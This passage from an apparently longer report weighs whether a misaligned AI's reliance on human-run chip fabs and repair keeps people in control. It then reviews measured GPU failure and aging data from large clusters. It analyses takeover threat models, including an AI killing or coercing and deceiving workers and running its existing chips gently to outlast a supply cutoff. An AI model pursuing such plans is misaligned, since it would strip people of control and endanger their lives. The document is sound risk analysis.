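# Chip manufacturing and hardware repair as a long-run limit on misaligned AI

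## The argument that AI depends on human-made chips

The most capable AI systems run on specialised chips that break and that only a handful of companies can make. Several writers have concluded that an AI system in conflict with people could not operate for long without them, because people make, install and repair its hardware. If so, people would keep some leverage over a hostile system even after it had won most of the conflict. But anyone who relied on this argument would probably find out too late if it was wrong.

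### Chips, data centres and fabs

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which consists mostly of multiplying and adding very large grids of numbers. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which began as a chip for video games. Google designs its own kind, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Manufacturers package most large accelerators with stacks of fast memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory. A server is one machine, usually holding several accelerators along with ordinary processors, power supplies and network cards. A data centre is a building full of servers, with the electricity and cooling they need and technicians who replace failed parts.

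The chips come from fabs, factories that build up circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon called wafers. The industry sorts its manufacturing methods into generations, or process nodes, with nominal sizes such as 3 nm. For the finest patterns at the most advanced nodes, fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light of very short wavelength. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the EUV machines. The rest of the supply chain is nearly as concentrated. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that one company dominates the supply of AI chips, another dominates their fabrication, and the fabs need equipment from still other firms. The first is Nvidia and the second is TSMC, in Taiwan.

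### Misalignment and the point of no return

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. It needn't be conscious or malicious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that a system might gather resources or keep itself running merely because doing so helps with some other task, though not every capable system must behave this way.

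They also distinguish between outcomes that people tend to lump together as "AI takeover", including extinction and permanent disempowerment. In permanent disempowerment, people lose their influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic way of getting it back, though they may live on in comfort. The difference matters for the supply of chips because extinction would remove every fab worker at once, while disempowered fab workers could keep working.

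The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer prevent a takeover. It may pass unnoticed, long before anything visibly goes wrong. A chip shortage that starts to limit the AI five years later would come too late to help, unless it let people regain control, in which case the point of no return had not yet been reached.

### The argument in steps

Different authors put the argument differently, and most leave some of it unstated. Written out, it has four premises and two conclusions:

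1. Accelerators fail. Sooner or later each one suffers a permanent failure, a fault that no restart, reset or repair can undo.
2. Whoever runs a failed accelerator must replace it or give up the work it did.
3. Replacement takes fabs, the suppliers of those fabs, and technicians to install what the fabs produce.
4. People do this work, and machines cannot take it over soon.
5. So an AI that kills these people, or loses their cooperation, loses its hardware.
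6. So people keep leverage over a misaligned AI until late in any attempt to take power.

The argument depends heavily on the word "soon" in premise 4. Let L be how long the existing chips could keep an AI running well enough to work on its own chip supply, and let T be how long it would need to get that supply going, starting without people. The AI runs out of hardware only if L is shorter than T. A five-year project to rebuild a fab would finish too late if chips last three years, but with 25 years to spare if they last thirty, even if every premise about fabs and technicians was true on the day the people disappeared. The argument therefore has to show that chip-making would stay too hard for the AI for longer than the existing chips last, not just that it is very hard.

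The last step, from 5 to 6, also needs a further assumption, because an AI can depend on people who have no leverage over it. To have leverage, they must know that the AI needs them, be able to withhold their work, and stay united while they do so. A fab engineer who believes that the AI's orders come from an ordinary customer, for example, has no leverage.

### Would killing everyone be suicide?

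Jeffrey Heninger's post for the research group AI Impacts, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (2023), is the clearest published statement of the argument. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on a very large scale. Heninger was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that losing to a much more capable AI could look like everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second.

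Heninger answers that one side can make its opponent lose without winning itself. Data centres need electricity from a grid that people run, and people make the spares for its countless breakable parts. GPUs, he writes, last about 5 to 7 years, and their replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with few firms at each step and much of the know-how held by engineers who learned it on the job. If an AI killed everyone in a society like the present one, it would also destroy the power supply and chip production that its hardware depends on.

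The strength of the conclusion varies within the paper. The title uses "might" and the opening uses "likely", but the text soon states flatly that "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI", and the ending mentions only a risk. AI Impacts' own newsletter for that quarter gave a mild version that is much easier to defend: AI systems rely too heavily on human-supported infrastructure to cause extinction easily without putting themselves at risk.

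The argument depends heavily on the figure of 5 to 7 years, because it sets L. Heninger treats this as a lifetime, after which a GPU has to be replaced. But data-centre owners also retire working GPUs because newer ones do more computing for the same electricity, so chips may leave service well before they would have failed. An AI that could not buy newer chips would have strong reason to keep using the old ones. The failure rate of accelerators has to be measured rather than inferred from an assumed lifetime.

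AI's dependence on the grid is also far more urgent than its dependence on chip manufacturing, because a power station without fuel deliveries or staff may stop within days or weeks. The reason for treating chips as the long-run limit is that solar panels and batteries can keep some machines running without a grid, while there is no comparable stopgap for making an advanced chip.

Heninger concedes that an AI might work out how to run its whole supply chain alone, but argues that it couldn't be confident of this without practising, and that people would notice practice on that scale more easily than they would notice a system lying about its goals. A reader on LessWrong, a discussion forum that carries a copy of the post, thought this missed the point of Yudkowsky's scenario, because a system able to kill everyone in an instant has presumably secured its independence already. The objection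 is fair, but accepting it means giving up the claim that such a thing could happen to a society like today's, since someone or something would first have to build that independence, which takes time.

A later essay by another author, *The Silicon Leash*, narrows the case to chips and strengthens it. It argues that even a superintelligent system would depend on the human-run chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years, and that it could not shorten this period by taking over the industry, because force would destroy the willing cooperation that good production depends on. The essay's evidence includes the 17 years ASML spent developing EUV lithography. But that is how long people took to invent the machines, which is a poor guide to how long an AI would need to learn to run existing ones.

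### Self-sufficient AI

The argument would stop applying if AI became self-sufficient. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluator METR, defines this condition in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. By her definition, a self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them, in which the AI systems could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

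The definition covers what companies have actually built as well as what AI could do in principle. For example, if a model could run a power station through robots but people still ran all the power stations, and those people then died, the power might fail before the model got robots in place. Cotra sees this as a strength of the definition because she expects AI companies, fabs and equipment makers to automate their own work as soon as they can.

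The definition also requires growth. The AI systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the equipment they run on just to keep running. They could at first multiply by making their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but Cotra expects these gains to run out eventually. After that, they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, print chips and put up new buildings and power plants.

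Nobody thinks that AI has reached this stage. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree widely about when AI systems will. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars, puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he allows a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. They differ mainly over how fast robots will become cheap, durable and easy to repair. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and she would like someone to work the number out properly and track it as it falls.

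Self-sufficiency is a late milestone. According to Cotra, AI systems would need it to survive killing everyone, but not to take control. She finds it plausible that AI could securely control the world while still depending on people for important physical work. In that case, premise 4 would be true and conclusion 6 false.

### Surviving, growing and being weakened

Someone who says that AI "needs" human-made chips may mean that without them AI could not survive, could not grow, or would be weakened for a time. The evidence and implications differ for each claim.

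The claim that AI could not survive means that, before new chips arrived, its stock of working chips would fall below the minimum it needs to run. Heninger's talk of suicide depends on this claim. The claim that AI could not grow is much weaker, since the AI would keep running with no more hardware than it started with. An AI that is temporarily weakened would lose computing power for some years, then recover once it had learned to make chips or had brought people back to make them.

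If the supply of new chips ended, AI systems would stop gaining hardware long before their survival was in doubt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they hold ten million accelerators when the last new chip arrives, and that ten thousand would be enough to run one capable system and the robots it needs. The stock of hardware stops growing that day, and the AI weakens as chips fail, but its survival is in doubt only after 999 of every 1,000 have failed.

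That lean period matters more if many people are still alive. Even six months could decide the outcome if large numbers of them are organised and looking for an opening, whereas twenty years would do little more than delay the AI if everyone is dead. The modest claim about the AI's weakness may therefore matter more in practice than the dramatic one about its survival, at least in a takeover that leaves people alive.

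This also explains some misunderstandings. Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires indefinite growth, so an AI population can fall well short of it and still run for decades on its existing chips. A reader who concludes that AI would soon die without people because it is not self-sufficient confuses growth with survival.

### Where the replies bear

Critics of the argument rarely dispute all of it. Most of them attack one step, and it matters which.

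Some people accept premise 1, that accelerators fail, but doubt that they fail fast enough to matter, or expect the AI to start with a stockpile so large that it can lose most of it. If they are right, L increases and survival becomes much easier, but growing does not become easier, because a stockpile only shrinks.

Better algorithms offer a reply to premise 2, the choice between replacing a chip and giving up its work. If algorithmic efficiency, the AI capability that a given amount of computation yields, rises faster than chips fail, a shrinking stock can do the same work or more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* makes the general point that if capable systems came to need fewer resources, AI would depend less on physical equipment and become more like ordinary software in this respect. The same reply applies to growth, but only up to the limit that Cotra expects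 software savings to reach.

Robots and automated fabs bear on premise 4, that machines cannot take over the work soon, and would shorten T. Their effects differ, because a robot that can change a failed part in a server makes existing hardware last longer but produces no new chips. Heninger anticipated the reply about robots, noting that most people have perfectly good hands and still find particular skills hard to learn. Readers on LessWrong raised the possibility that an AI might find a much simpler way to make its hardware. That would undercut premise 3 as well, since the replacements would no longer have to come from anything like today's fabs and their suppliers.

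These replies reinforce one another. If an AI's chips last twice as long as expected and it needs half as many of them, it has much more time to learn how to run a fab. A critic who thinks each reply is weak on its own may still find the combination hard to answer.

A different reply, which can grant all four premises, is that an AI could capture the existing industry. It would keep the fabs running by hiring, deceiving, threatening or governing the people it needs. Conclusion 5 would then not apply, because the AI would have neither killed the workers nor lost their cooperation. Heninger answers that an AI would have to win over all the relevant people, spread across many countries, which is harder than persuading a small group of its choosing. How much harder depends on how many people there are. Lee thinks an AI directing willing people through cameras and earpieces could run a whole society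 a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he expects it would need tens of millions of them. Cotra thinks the number could fall to thousands or even hundreds, at which point a few coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough.

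## What fails in large AI clusters, and how often

Accelerators do fail, as premise 1 of the argument holds, but the argument also depends on how often they fail, because the failure rate largely determines L, how long an AI could keep running on the chips it already has. Most public figures come from companies that train large models, and these companies mainly count interruptions, events that stop a computing job. A dead chip can cause an interruption, but so can a loose cable or a software bug. The argument depends on the rate of permanent failures, which is much lower than the interruption rate and much harder to find.

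### Why one fault stops thousands of chips

Developers train a large model on thousands of GPUs at once, usually synchronously. In each step, every GPU computes its share of the gradients, which determine how the model should change. The GPUs then exchange gradients, and all of them apply the change before the next step begins. Each GPU needs the others' results to continue, so when one drops out, the rest sit idle. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of training on 504 GPUs, describes runs in which hundreds of GPUs work synchronously for weeks and engineers have to treat interruptions as routine. Drawing on their work at Meta, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that the communication software usually needs a complete list of GPUs at the start, so after one failure all of them have to set up their connections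 again.

Larger jobs are interrupted more often, even if their chips are just as reliable. If each server causes an average of r interruptions a day, and faults are independent, a job on N servers is interrupted N × r times a day on average, or once every 1/(N × r) days. If each GPU caused one interruption every ten years, a job on 16,384 GPUs would stop about every five hours.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) checked this rule against 11 months of records from two Meta clusters. Together, the clusters had about 24,000 A100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020. The rule fitted well for jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs. For larger jobs, the paper projects an interruption every 1.8 hours at 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes at 131,072.

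To limit the work lost to interruptions, a training job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state from which it can resume. Each interruption then loses only the work done since the last checkpoint, on average half an interval, plus the time to restart. Saving more often reduces the lost work but takes more time. If one save takes w minutes and interruptions come every M minutes, saving every d minutes wastes a fraction of about w/d + d/(2M) of the time. This fraction is smallest when d = √(2wM), a classic result that Kokolis and colleagues apply to their clusters.

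At 16,384 GPUs, the projected mean time between failures (M) is 108 minutes. If saving the job's progress takes five minutes, the job should save about every 33 minutes. If each restart takes another five minutes, the job would do useful work only about 70% of the time, according to the formula. If a save takes ten seconds, the best interval is six minutes and the useful share rises to about 90%, even though the hardware fails just as often.

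An AI system trying to stay in operation would not need to run a training job across thousands of chips. A trained model can usually run on one server or a small group of servers, so a fault stops only the copies there. Training jobs stop often because they tie thousands of chips together, so reports of these stoppages make individual chips seem less reliable than they are.

### Llama 3 and the figure of 9% a year

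The best-known failure data, now mainly of historical interest, come from Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days. Of these, 47 were planned, for purposes such as firmware upgrades, and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, including 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

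Running 16,384 GPUs for 54 days amounts to about 2,420 GPU-years, so the 419 unexpected interruptions from all causes equal about 0.17 per GPU per year. Counting only the 220 that Meta traced to faulty GPUs and HBM gives about 0.09, which is the source of the widely quoted claim that 9% of GPUs fail each year.

The 9% figure counts interruptions rather than permanent failures. A GPU that stops the job twice counts twice, and one that an engineer resets and returns to service counts as much as one that is scrapped. Meta's report gives no number for how many of the GPUs behind those 220 interruptions returned to service, so 9% is closer to an upper bound on the permanent failure rate in that run than to an estimate of it. If 9% of GPUs did fail permanently each year, a stock without replacements would halve in seven or eight years, not far from the lifetime of 5 to 7 years that Heninger assumed.

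Other numbers from the same run have changed meaning as people repeated them. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta for a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours. But that interval matches all 466 interruptions over the 54 days, including planned maintenance and software bugs. Hardware problems caused 78% of the 419 unplanned interruptions, or about one every four hours.

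Despite the interruptions, Meta kept the run doing useful work more than 90% of the time. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, because software handled the rest. That count covers only interventions to keep the job running. Technicians still had to deal with any hardware that had broken, and Meta does not say how many parts they replaced.

### Meta's later runs

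Salpekar and colleagues give a newer set of figures, from a training job that ran repeatedly on about 32,000 GPUs. The causes had shifted a good deal since Llama 3:

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU (computing part) | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| High-bandwidth memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe connections | not listed | 122 (18%) |
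| Communication timeouts | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Operating-system faults and reboots | not listed | 77 (11%) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%), with other numerical errors |
| Everything else | 65 (16%) | 50 (7%) |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

Hardware again accounted for 78% of interruptions, but faults in the GPU's computing part fell from first place to fourth. Salpekar and colleagues credit fixes for particular faults and the "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". The isolation makes the improvement harder to interpret, because taking suspect GPUs out of use earlier reduces interruptions but may increase the number of GPUs out of use. Some of the other hardware trouble came from a software fault, a firmware bug that locked storage drives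 into a read-only state.

Meta's later job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, that is about 0.10 interruptions per GPU per year, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3. Faults in the GPUs' computing part and in HBM caused 30% of the interruptions, or about 0.03 per GPU per year. This 3% rate is comparable to the widely cited 9% for Llama 3, which was calculated the same way.

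The same paper gives a failure rate of one every 18 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs, which is 80 a day, or about 0.29 per GPU per year. This does not fit the figure for 32,000 GPUs, which is 0.10 per GPU per year. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 50 minutes. On the simple model, adding GPUs should increase the total number of interruptions but not the rate per GPU.

There are a few possible explanations. Jobs of this size spread over several buildings, so they need more network equipment, and they may expose faults that smaller jobs do not. The 18-minute figure may instead come from data on older hardware, since the paper calls it an estimate in one place and production data in another. The larger of the two A100 clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied had 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day, which at 100,000 GPUs would be almost exactly one every 18 minutes,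 though the match may be a coincidence. Under any of these explanations, the figure is not a sound basis for estimating how long chips last.

How much training time a given failure rate wastes depends on software. With ordinary synchronous training, Salpekar and colleagues needed about ten minutes to recover from each failure, leaving eight useful minutes out of every 18, or 44%. They then divided the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each training a copy of the model on different data. When a GPU failed, only its group had to restart while the others kept training. Failures were just as frequent, but the stoppage fell to three minutes and useful time rose to 80%.

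Failure rates also vary widely between clusters with the same chips. The smaller A100 cluster had 2.34 failures per 1,000 servers per day, little more than a third of the larger one's rate, although Meta had built both to the same design. Kokolis and colleagues suspect that heavier work put more strain on the larger cluster's GPUs. The larger cluster's rate also ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 within a year, as a driver bug came and went, a new check began to detect faults that had probably already been there, and a few servers developed bad network links.

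A few defective servers caused many of the job failures. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 "lemon" servers, which repeatedly caused jobs to fail even though they passed routine checks. They made up less than 2% of either cluster. Once Meta began finding and removing such servers, the failure rate of jobs on more than 512 GPUs fell from 14% to 4%. GPUs were at fault in 28% of the lemons, and ordinary memory modules in another 21%. An average failure rate per GPU therefore doesn't show the large difference between a few defective machines and the majority, which seldom cause trouble.

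### Most interruptions leave the chip usable

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, October 2026), a paper on faster recovery from failures, classifies failures by what the hardware needs afterwards. After a "hardware-operable" failure, training can resume on the same GPUs without a reset, repair or replacement. For example, a memory error may kill the program using the faulty memory, while the GPU blocks off that memory and stays available. Or a network link may drop briefly and leave programs hanging after it has come back. A "fatal" failure requires the hardware to be reset, repaired or replaced.

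"Fatal" is misleading here because it includes failures that a reset fixes. Only some fatal failures are permanent in the sense of premise 1.

Kim and colleagues cite two estimates of how often a restart on the same hardware is enough to resolve a failure. In a study of 256 GPUs, a restart could resolve 73% of failures. In 19 ByteDance jobs, each on at least 9,600 GPUs, the share was 22.7%. Part of the difference probably comes from ByteDance's procedure. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance's system removes a machine at once when monitoring points clearly to it, and tries a restart on the same hardware only after diagnostic tests have found nothing wrong. The 22.7% therefore leaves out failures in which the removed machine would also have worked after a restart.

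Removing machines solved another 32.5% of the failures in the ByteDance jobs, and undoing recent code changes solved 9.2%. But removal is a poor measure of broken hardware, because ByteDance deliberately removes more machines than it needs to. Thousands of GPUs stand idle while engineers look for the exact fault, so replacing a whole group of machines with spare servers and investigating later wastes less GPU time. In one case the system removed six machines, and several days of testing found defective GPUs in two of them.

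Error messages can be misleading about the cause of a crash. Broken HBM can cause illegal memory access errors, but so can software. Wan and colleagues traced 62 crashes with this error in a month of large jobs, and attributed 41 to mistakes in users' code and 21 to infrastructure, which includes both software and hardware.

The number of GPUs an operator physically replaces is a better guide to permanent failure than interruptions are. Kokolis and colleagues report that Meta swapped GPUs about three times as often in its larger A100 cluster as in its smaller one. That is close to the ratio between the two clusters' interruption rates, which suggests that interruptions are some indication of physical wear. But the evidence is thin, because it covers only two clusters and the paper does not give the number of swaps behind the ratio.

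*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 895 days of operation for the 448 A100s in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and 146 days for its 608 H100s. The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, which can stop a job or put a server out of use, and the H100s logged 1,821. Over the same periods, the operators replaced four A100s, which had failed to start up, and two H100s, which had memory errors that the chips could no longer work around.

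This works out to about 13 critical errors per A100 per year, but only about 0.4% of the A100s were replaced each year. The H100s had about 7 critical errors each per year, and about 0.8% were replaced. There were roughly 3,700 logged errors for every A100 replaced. Resets and reboots cleared most of the errors that needed action. Returning a server to service took a little under an hour on average for the A100s and a little over two hours for the H100s.

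About a quarter of the A100 errors came from a small helper processor on the GPU that takes over tasks from the driver software. When it stops responding, the GPU is unusable until someone resets it, and in one case the server was out of use for 23 hours. The cause can be a bug in the processor's firmware or a heavy workload. The H100s had only three such errors, which Cui and colleagues attribute partly to better drivers. A tally of errors would count each of these as a critical GPU failure, although many involved no damage.

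Replacement rates of under 1% are far below the 9% from Llama 3, but they are based on six events. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.9% a year for the A100s, and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. Delta's GPUs were also used less than those in a large training run, which are busy almost all the time. Cui and colleagues put average use at about 51% for the A100s and 20% for the H100s, which were still new.

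Newer chips are more reliable in some ways and less reliable in others. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a report that the average time to failure is twice as long for an H100 as for an A100, and that GPU servers fail far more often than ordinary cloud servers. On Delta, servers with H100s also ran longer between critical errors, at 292 hours compared with 154 for servers with A100s. But memory errors that the GPU could not correct were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on the H100s, occurring about once every ten years compared with once every 32 years on the A100s. Much of the increase is due to the H100s having more memory, 96 gigabytes rather than 40.

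An uncorrectable memory error seldom makes a GPU unusable. The A100 and H100 each have 512 spare rows of memory and can substitute one for a row that goes bad. If this fails, the GPU can often confine the error by stopping the affected program. Together, these methods kept Delta's H100s usable after 92% of uncorrectable errors. But the spare rows can run out, and Nvidia did not add more when it enlarged the memory. The H100s had eight failed substitutions in 146 days, while the A100s had none in 895 days. Memory was also the leading cause of failures in Meta's later job, so HBM looks like the part of a recent accelerator most likely to fail first.

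### Chips that compute wrongly

In silent data corruption, a chip keeps running but produces wrong results without reporting an error. Error-correcting codes protect the memory well, but a defect in the arithmetic circuits can go unnoticed. Wan and colleagues explain that in synchronous training, one machine's corrupted gradient enters the shared update and contaminates the model on every other machine, making it hard to tell where the error began.

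Meta attributed six interruptions in the Llama 3 run to silent data corruption. In the later job, 37 interruptions came from corruption and other numerical errors, and Salpekar and colleagues traced all of them to seven servers. Finding each server took between several hours and several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of the model's two trillion, suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which server had handled that part of the model and tested it.

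They also built a more systematic check, which runs the same few training steps on a server several times with every source of randomness switched off. The results should be identical, so any difference means the server is faulty.

ByteDance instead repeats the failing job on smaller groups of machines. Take 24 machines, numbered from 0 to 23. The first round tests six groups of four consecutive machines, and the fault appears in the group of machines 12 to 15. The second round groups every sixth machine together, and the fault appears in the group of machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups. Wan and colleagues needed this method for 1.23% of failures in the 19 large jobs, and in their experience the fault is usually in a single machine.

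The frequency of silent corruption is uncertain because published counts include only the cases someone noticed. Kokolis and colleagues left it out of their analysis but mention that users of their clusters rarely complained about it. Silent corruption could shorten the useful life of a stock of chips, because some chips that appear healthy would have to come out of service or have their work checked. But the checks are software, and an AI system able to run its own data centre could presumably run them without human help.

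### The number that nobody publishes

Estimating L well would require following a large group of accelerators from installation and recording when each one stopped working for good. No operator of a large AI cluster has published the share of its chips that fail and never return to use. Meta published figures on interruptions, plus the ratio of swaps between its two A100 clusters, and ByteDance published figures on the steps that got its jobs running again. The Delta study counts six replaced GPUs but does not follow them after removal. The closest to a full record is several years of GPU lifetimes on the Titan supercomputer, whose chips are much older.

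Kokolis and colleagues call a fault "permanent" if a vendor has to repair or replace the hardware, so some of their permanently faulty GPUs may have returned to service after a repair. Even a published rate of permanent faults, in this sense, would overstate how many GPUs are lost for good.

The estimates range from a replacement rate of under 1% a year on lightly used machines at Delta to Llama 3's 9%, which counts every GPU and HBM fault that stopped the job. The true rate under heavy use is probably between the two, and Meta's later figure of about 3% suggests it is well below 9%.

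Some of the chips that operators remove as faulty would still be usable. A GPU that fails once a month is too unreliable for a job in which each failure halts 32,000 other GPUs, but it could run one copy of a model on its own server with a restart once a month.

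## How chips age and how long they can be made to last

Meta's Llama 3 run lasted 54 days, and the longest record from Delta covers less than two and a half years. We can't predict how long an AI could keep its chips running from the failure rates of such young machines, because a chip's chance of failing changes with age. If chips failed permanently at a steady 3% a year, more than half would still work after twenty years, but if they all began to wear out in year six, hardly any might still work by then.

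### Early failures, random failures and wear-out

Reliability engineers divide the life of a product into three periods. In the first, manufacturing defects cause failures, so the failure rate starts high and falls as the weak units drop out. In the long middle period, failures are random and a unit's age doesn't affect its chance of failing. In the last period, the rate rises again because damage has slowly built up in all the units. A graph of the failure rate against age is therefore shaped like a bathtub.

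Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had failures in its first months. According to Oak Ridge Today, a local news site, the connectors between its main processors and its GPUs had too much gold on their pins. The gold reacted with the solder, which became unstable and cracked. Titan had about 20,000 of these connectors.

An AI that took over chips already in service would face few such failures, since people would already have dealt with most of them. Wear-out would be a much bigger problem for it, and at least four processes contribute to wear-out.

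In electromigration, electrons flowing through a chip's metal wires push the metal atoms along, leaving gaps in some places and heaps in others, until a wire breaks or touches another wire. Thin wires carrying heavy currents are the most affected.

Transistors also switch more slowly as they age. A transistor switches on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and years of voltage and heat raise that threshold by trapping electric charge in the insulating layer under the gate. The chip then starts to make errors at its rated speed but seldom fails completely, and lowering its clock speed can make it reliable again.

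Breakdown of the insulating layers is more final. Defects build up in a layer until they form a path through it, and current leaking along that path can ruin the transistor. In the thinnest layers, lowering the voltage by 5% can make the insulation last several times longer.

Solder fatigue happens outside the silicon, in the joints that hold the chip to its package and the package to its board. The chip, package and board expand by different amounts as they warm up, so every cycle of heating and cooling strains the joints and makes cracks grow. The number of cycles a joint survives falls roughly with the square of the temperature swing, so halving the swing allows about four times as many cycles. Running a chip steadily is therefore easier on its solder than stopping and starting it often.

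### Running chips gently

In the late 1960s James Black, an engineer at Motorola, worked out how the life of a wire under electromigration depends on current and temperature. Black's equation is

MTTF = A × j^(−n) × e^(Ea/kT)

MTTF is the mean time to failure, A is a constant for the particular wire, j is the current density (current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area), and n is usually between 1 and 2. The last term is the Arrhenius factor, which also describes how temperature speeds up many chemical reactions. Ea is the energy an atom needs to move, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T is the absolute temperature.

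Suppose the owner of a chip that runs at 85°C on coolant at 35°C lowers both its voltage and its clock speed by 15%. The power used for switching varies with the clock speed times the square of the voltage, so it falls to 0.85³, or 61%, of what it was. The chip then runs about 30 degrees above the coolant instead of 50, at roughly 65°C. The current, which is power divided by voltage, falls to 72%. With n = 2 and Ea = 0.7 electronvolts, both ordinary textbook values, the lower temperature makes the wiring last 3.8 times as long and the lower current makes it last 1.9 times as long, for a combined factor of about seven. The chip does at most 15% less work per second.

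The factor of seven applies only to the wiring. Manufacturers typically design wiring to last around ten years under hard use, so on a chip treated this way something else would probably fail first. Lower voltage and temperature also slow the other aging processes, though by different amounts. An owner who didn't expect to get new chips would therefore have good reason to accept the loss of speed.

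### Seven years of GPUs on Titan

The best long record of GPU failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs, one in each server. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 19,319 GPUs installed in Titan before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22%) had one of two major types of failure. In 3,093 cases, the failure was a double-bit error, a memory fault that the GPU could detect but not correct. In the other 1,127, the server's main processor lost its connection to the GPU.

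The failures clustered at around three and a half years. In the fitted model, the rate of lost connections rises with about the fourth power of a GPU's age, so a GPU was about 16 times as likely to fail this way in a given month at four years old as at two. There was little sign of this wear-out in the machine's early years.

Cooler GPUs lasted longer. Each of Titan's cabinets held three stacked cages of GPUs, and cold air entered at the bottom. Min and colleagues' estimates imply that GPUs in the bottom cage took about 1.8 times as long to develop memory errors as those in the top cage, and almost twice as long to lose their connection. GPUs in the row of cabinets near a wall, where heat escaped less easily, also tended to fail sooner. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) fitted a neural network to the same records and again found the highest risk in the top cage and the lowest in the bottom.

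Some of the other 78% of the older GPUs were taken out of service before 2019. *High Performance Computing Facility Operational Assessment 2016* (Adamson, Barker and colleagues, 2017) reports that in December 2016 Oak Ridge stopped waiting for GPUs to fail and began replacing those it expected to fail soon. Failures fell within a month. The full records cover more than 30,000 GPUs in a machine with room for 18,688, so Oak Ridge must have installed over 11,000 replacements. Far fewer GPUs than that had either type of failure, so many of those removed were probably still working, though the records leave out other kinds of fault.

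Averaged over Titan's life, the two types of failure were not especially common. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports a total running time of over 100,000 GPU-years, which gives roughly four failures per 100 GPUs per year. Most of these failures required a new GPU, so this figure is closer than Meta's counts of interruptions to a rate of permanent failures. But the failures were bunched in time, and a wave of failures in year four would affect a stock of chips without replacements very differently from a steady 4% loss each year.

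OLCF (2019), the facility that ran Titan, described deteriorating components in its review of 2017, the machine's fifth year, yet the system was available 98.1% of the time. Titan had staff on site and a supply of new GPUs, so the figure is weak evidence of how it would have fared without them.

### A faulty resistor

Wang, Oral and colleagues, in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*, trace most of these failures to a manufacturing defect outside the processor. The boards carried a type of resistor that could not withstand sulphur, and silver sulphide formed on the resistors and eventually broke the circuit. The damage was permanent, and Oak Ridge dealt with it by replacing the whole GPU. Even an idle GPU could fail this way, because current only had to be present at the resistor. A lighter workload would therefore not have prevented the failures, though keeping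 the GPUs cooler evidently helped.

A resistor costs a few cents, and the processor beside it was presumably still good. Oak Ridge had spare GPUs and users waiting, so swapping the whole unit made sense. Someone without spares could replace just the resistor, if they could find the faulty one and had the equipment and skill. The number of discarded GPUs therefore overestimates the number of worn-out processors, perhaps by a lot.

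Repair of this kind would not fix everything on a modern accelerator. Titan's GPUs had their memory in separate chips on the board, but a recent accelerator's HBM, which looks like the part most likely to fail first, sits inside the processor's package. Replacing a bad HBM stack is far harder than replacing a part on the board.

Titan also shows the risk of relying on identical parts. One wrong component, used on thousands of boards, caused thousands of failures at about the same age. Most of the world's AI accelerators belong to a few designs from the last few years, so a hidden flaw in one of them could disable a large share of the stock within a year or two. The GPUs that Oak Ridge installed from 2016 onwards had very few failures, but most were less than three years old when Titan shut down, so nobody knows how they would have aged.

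### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

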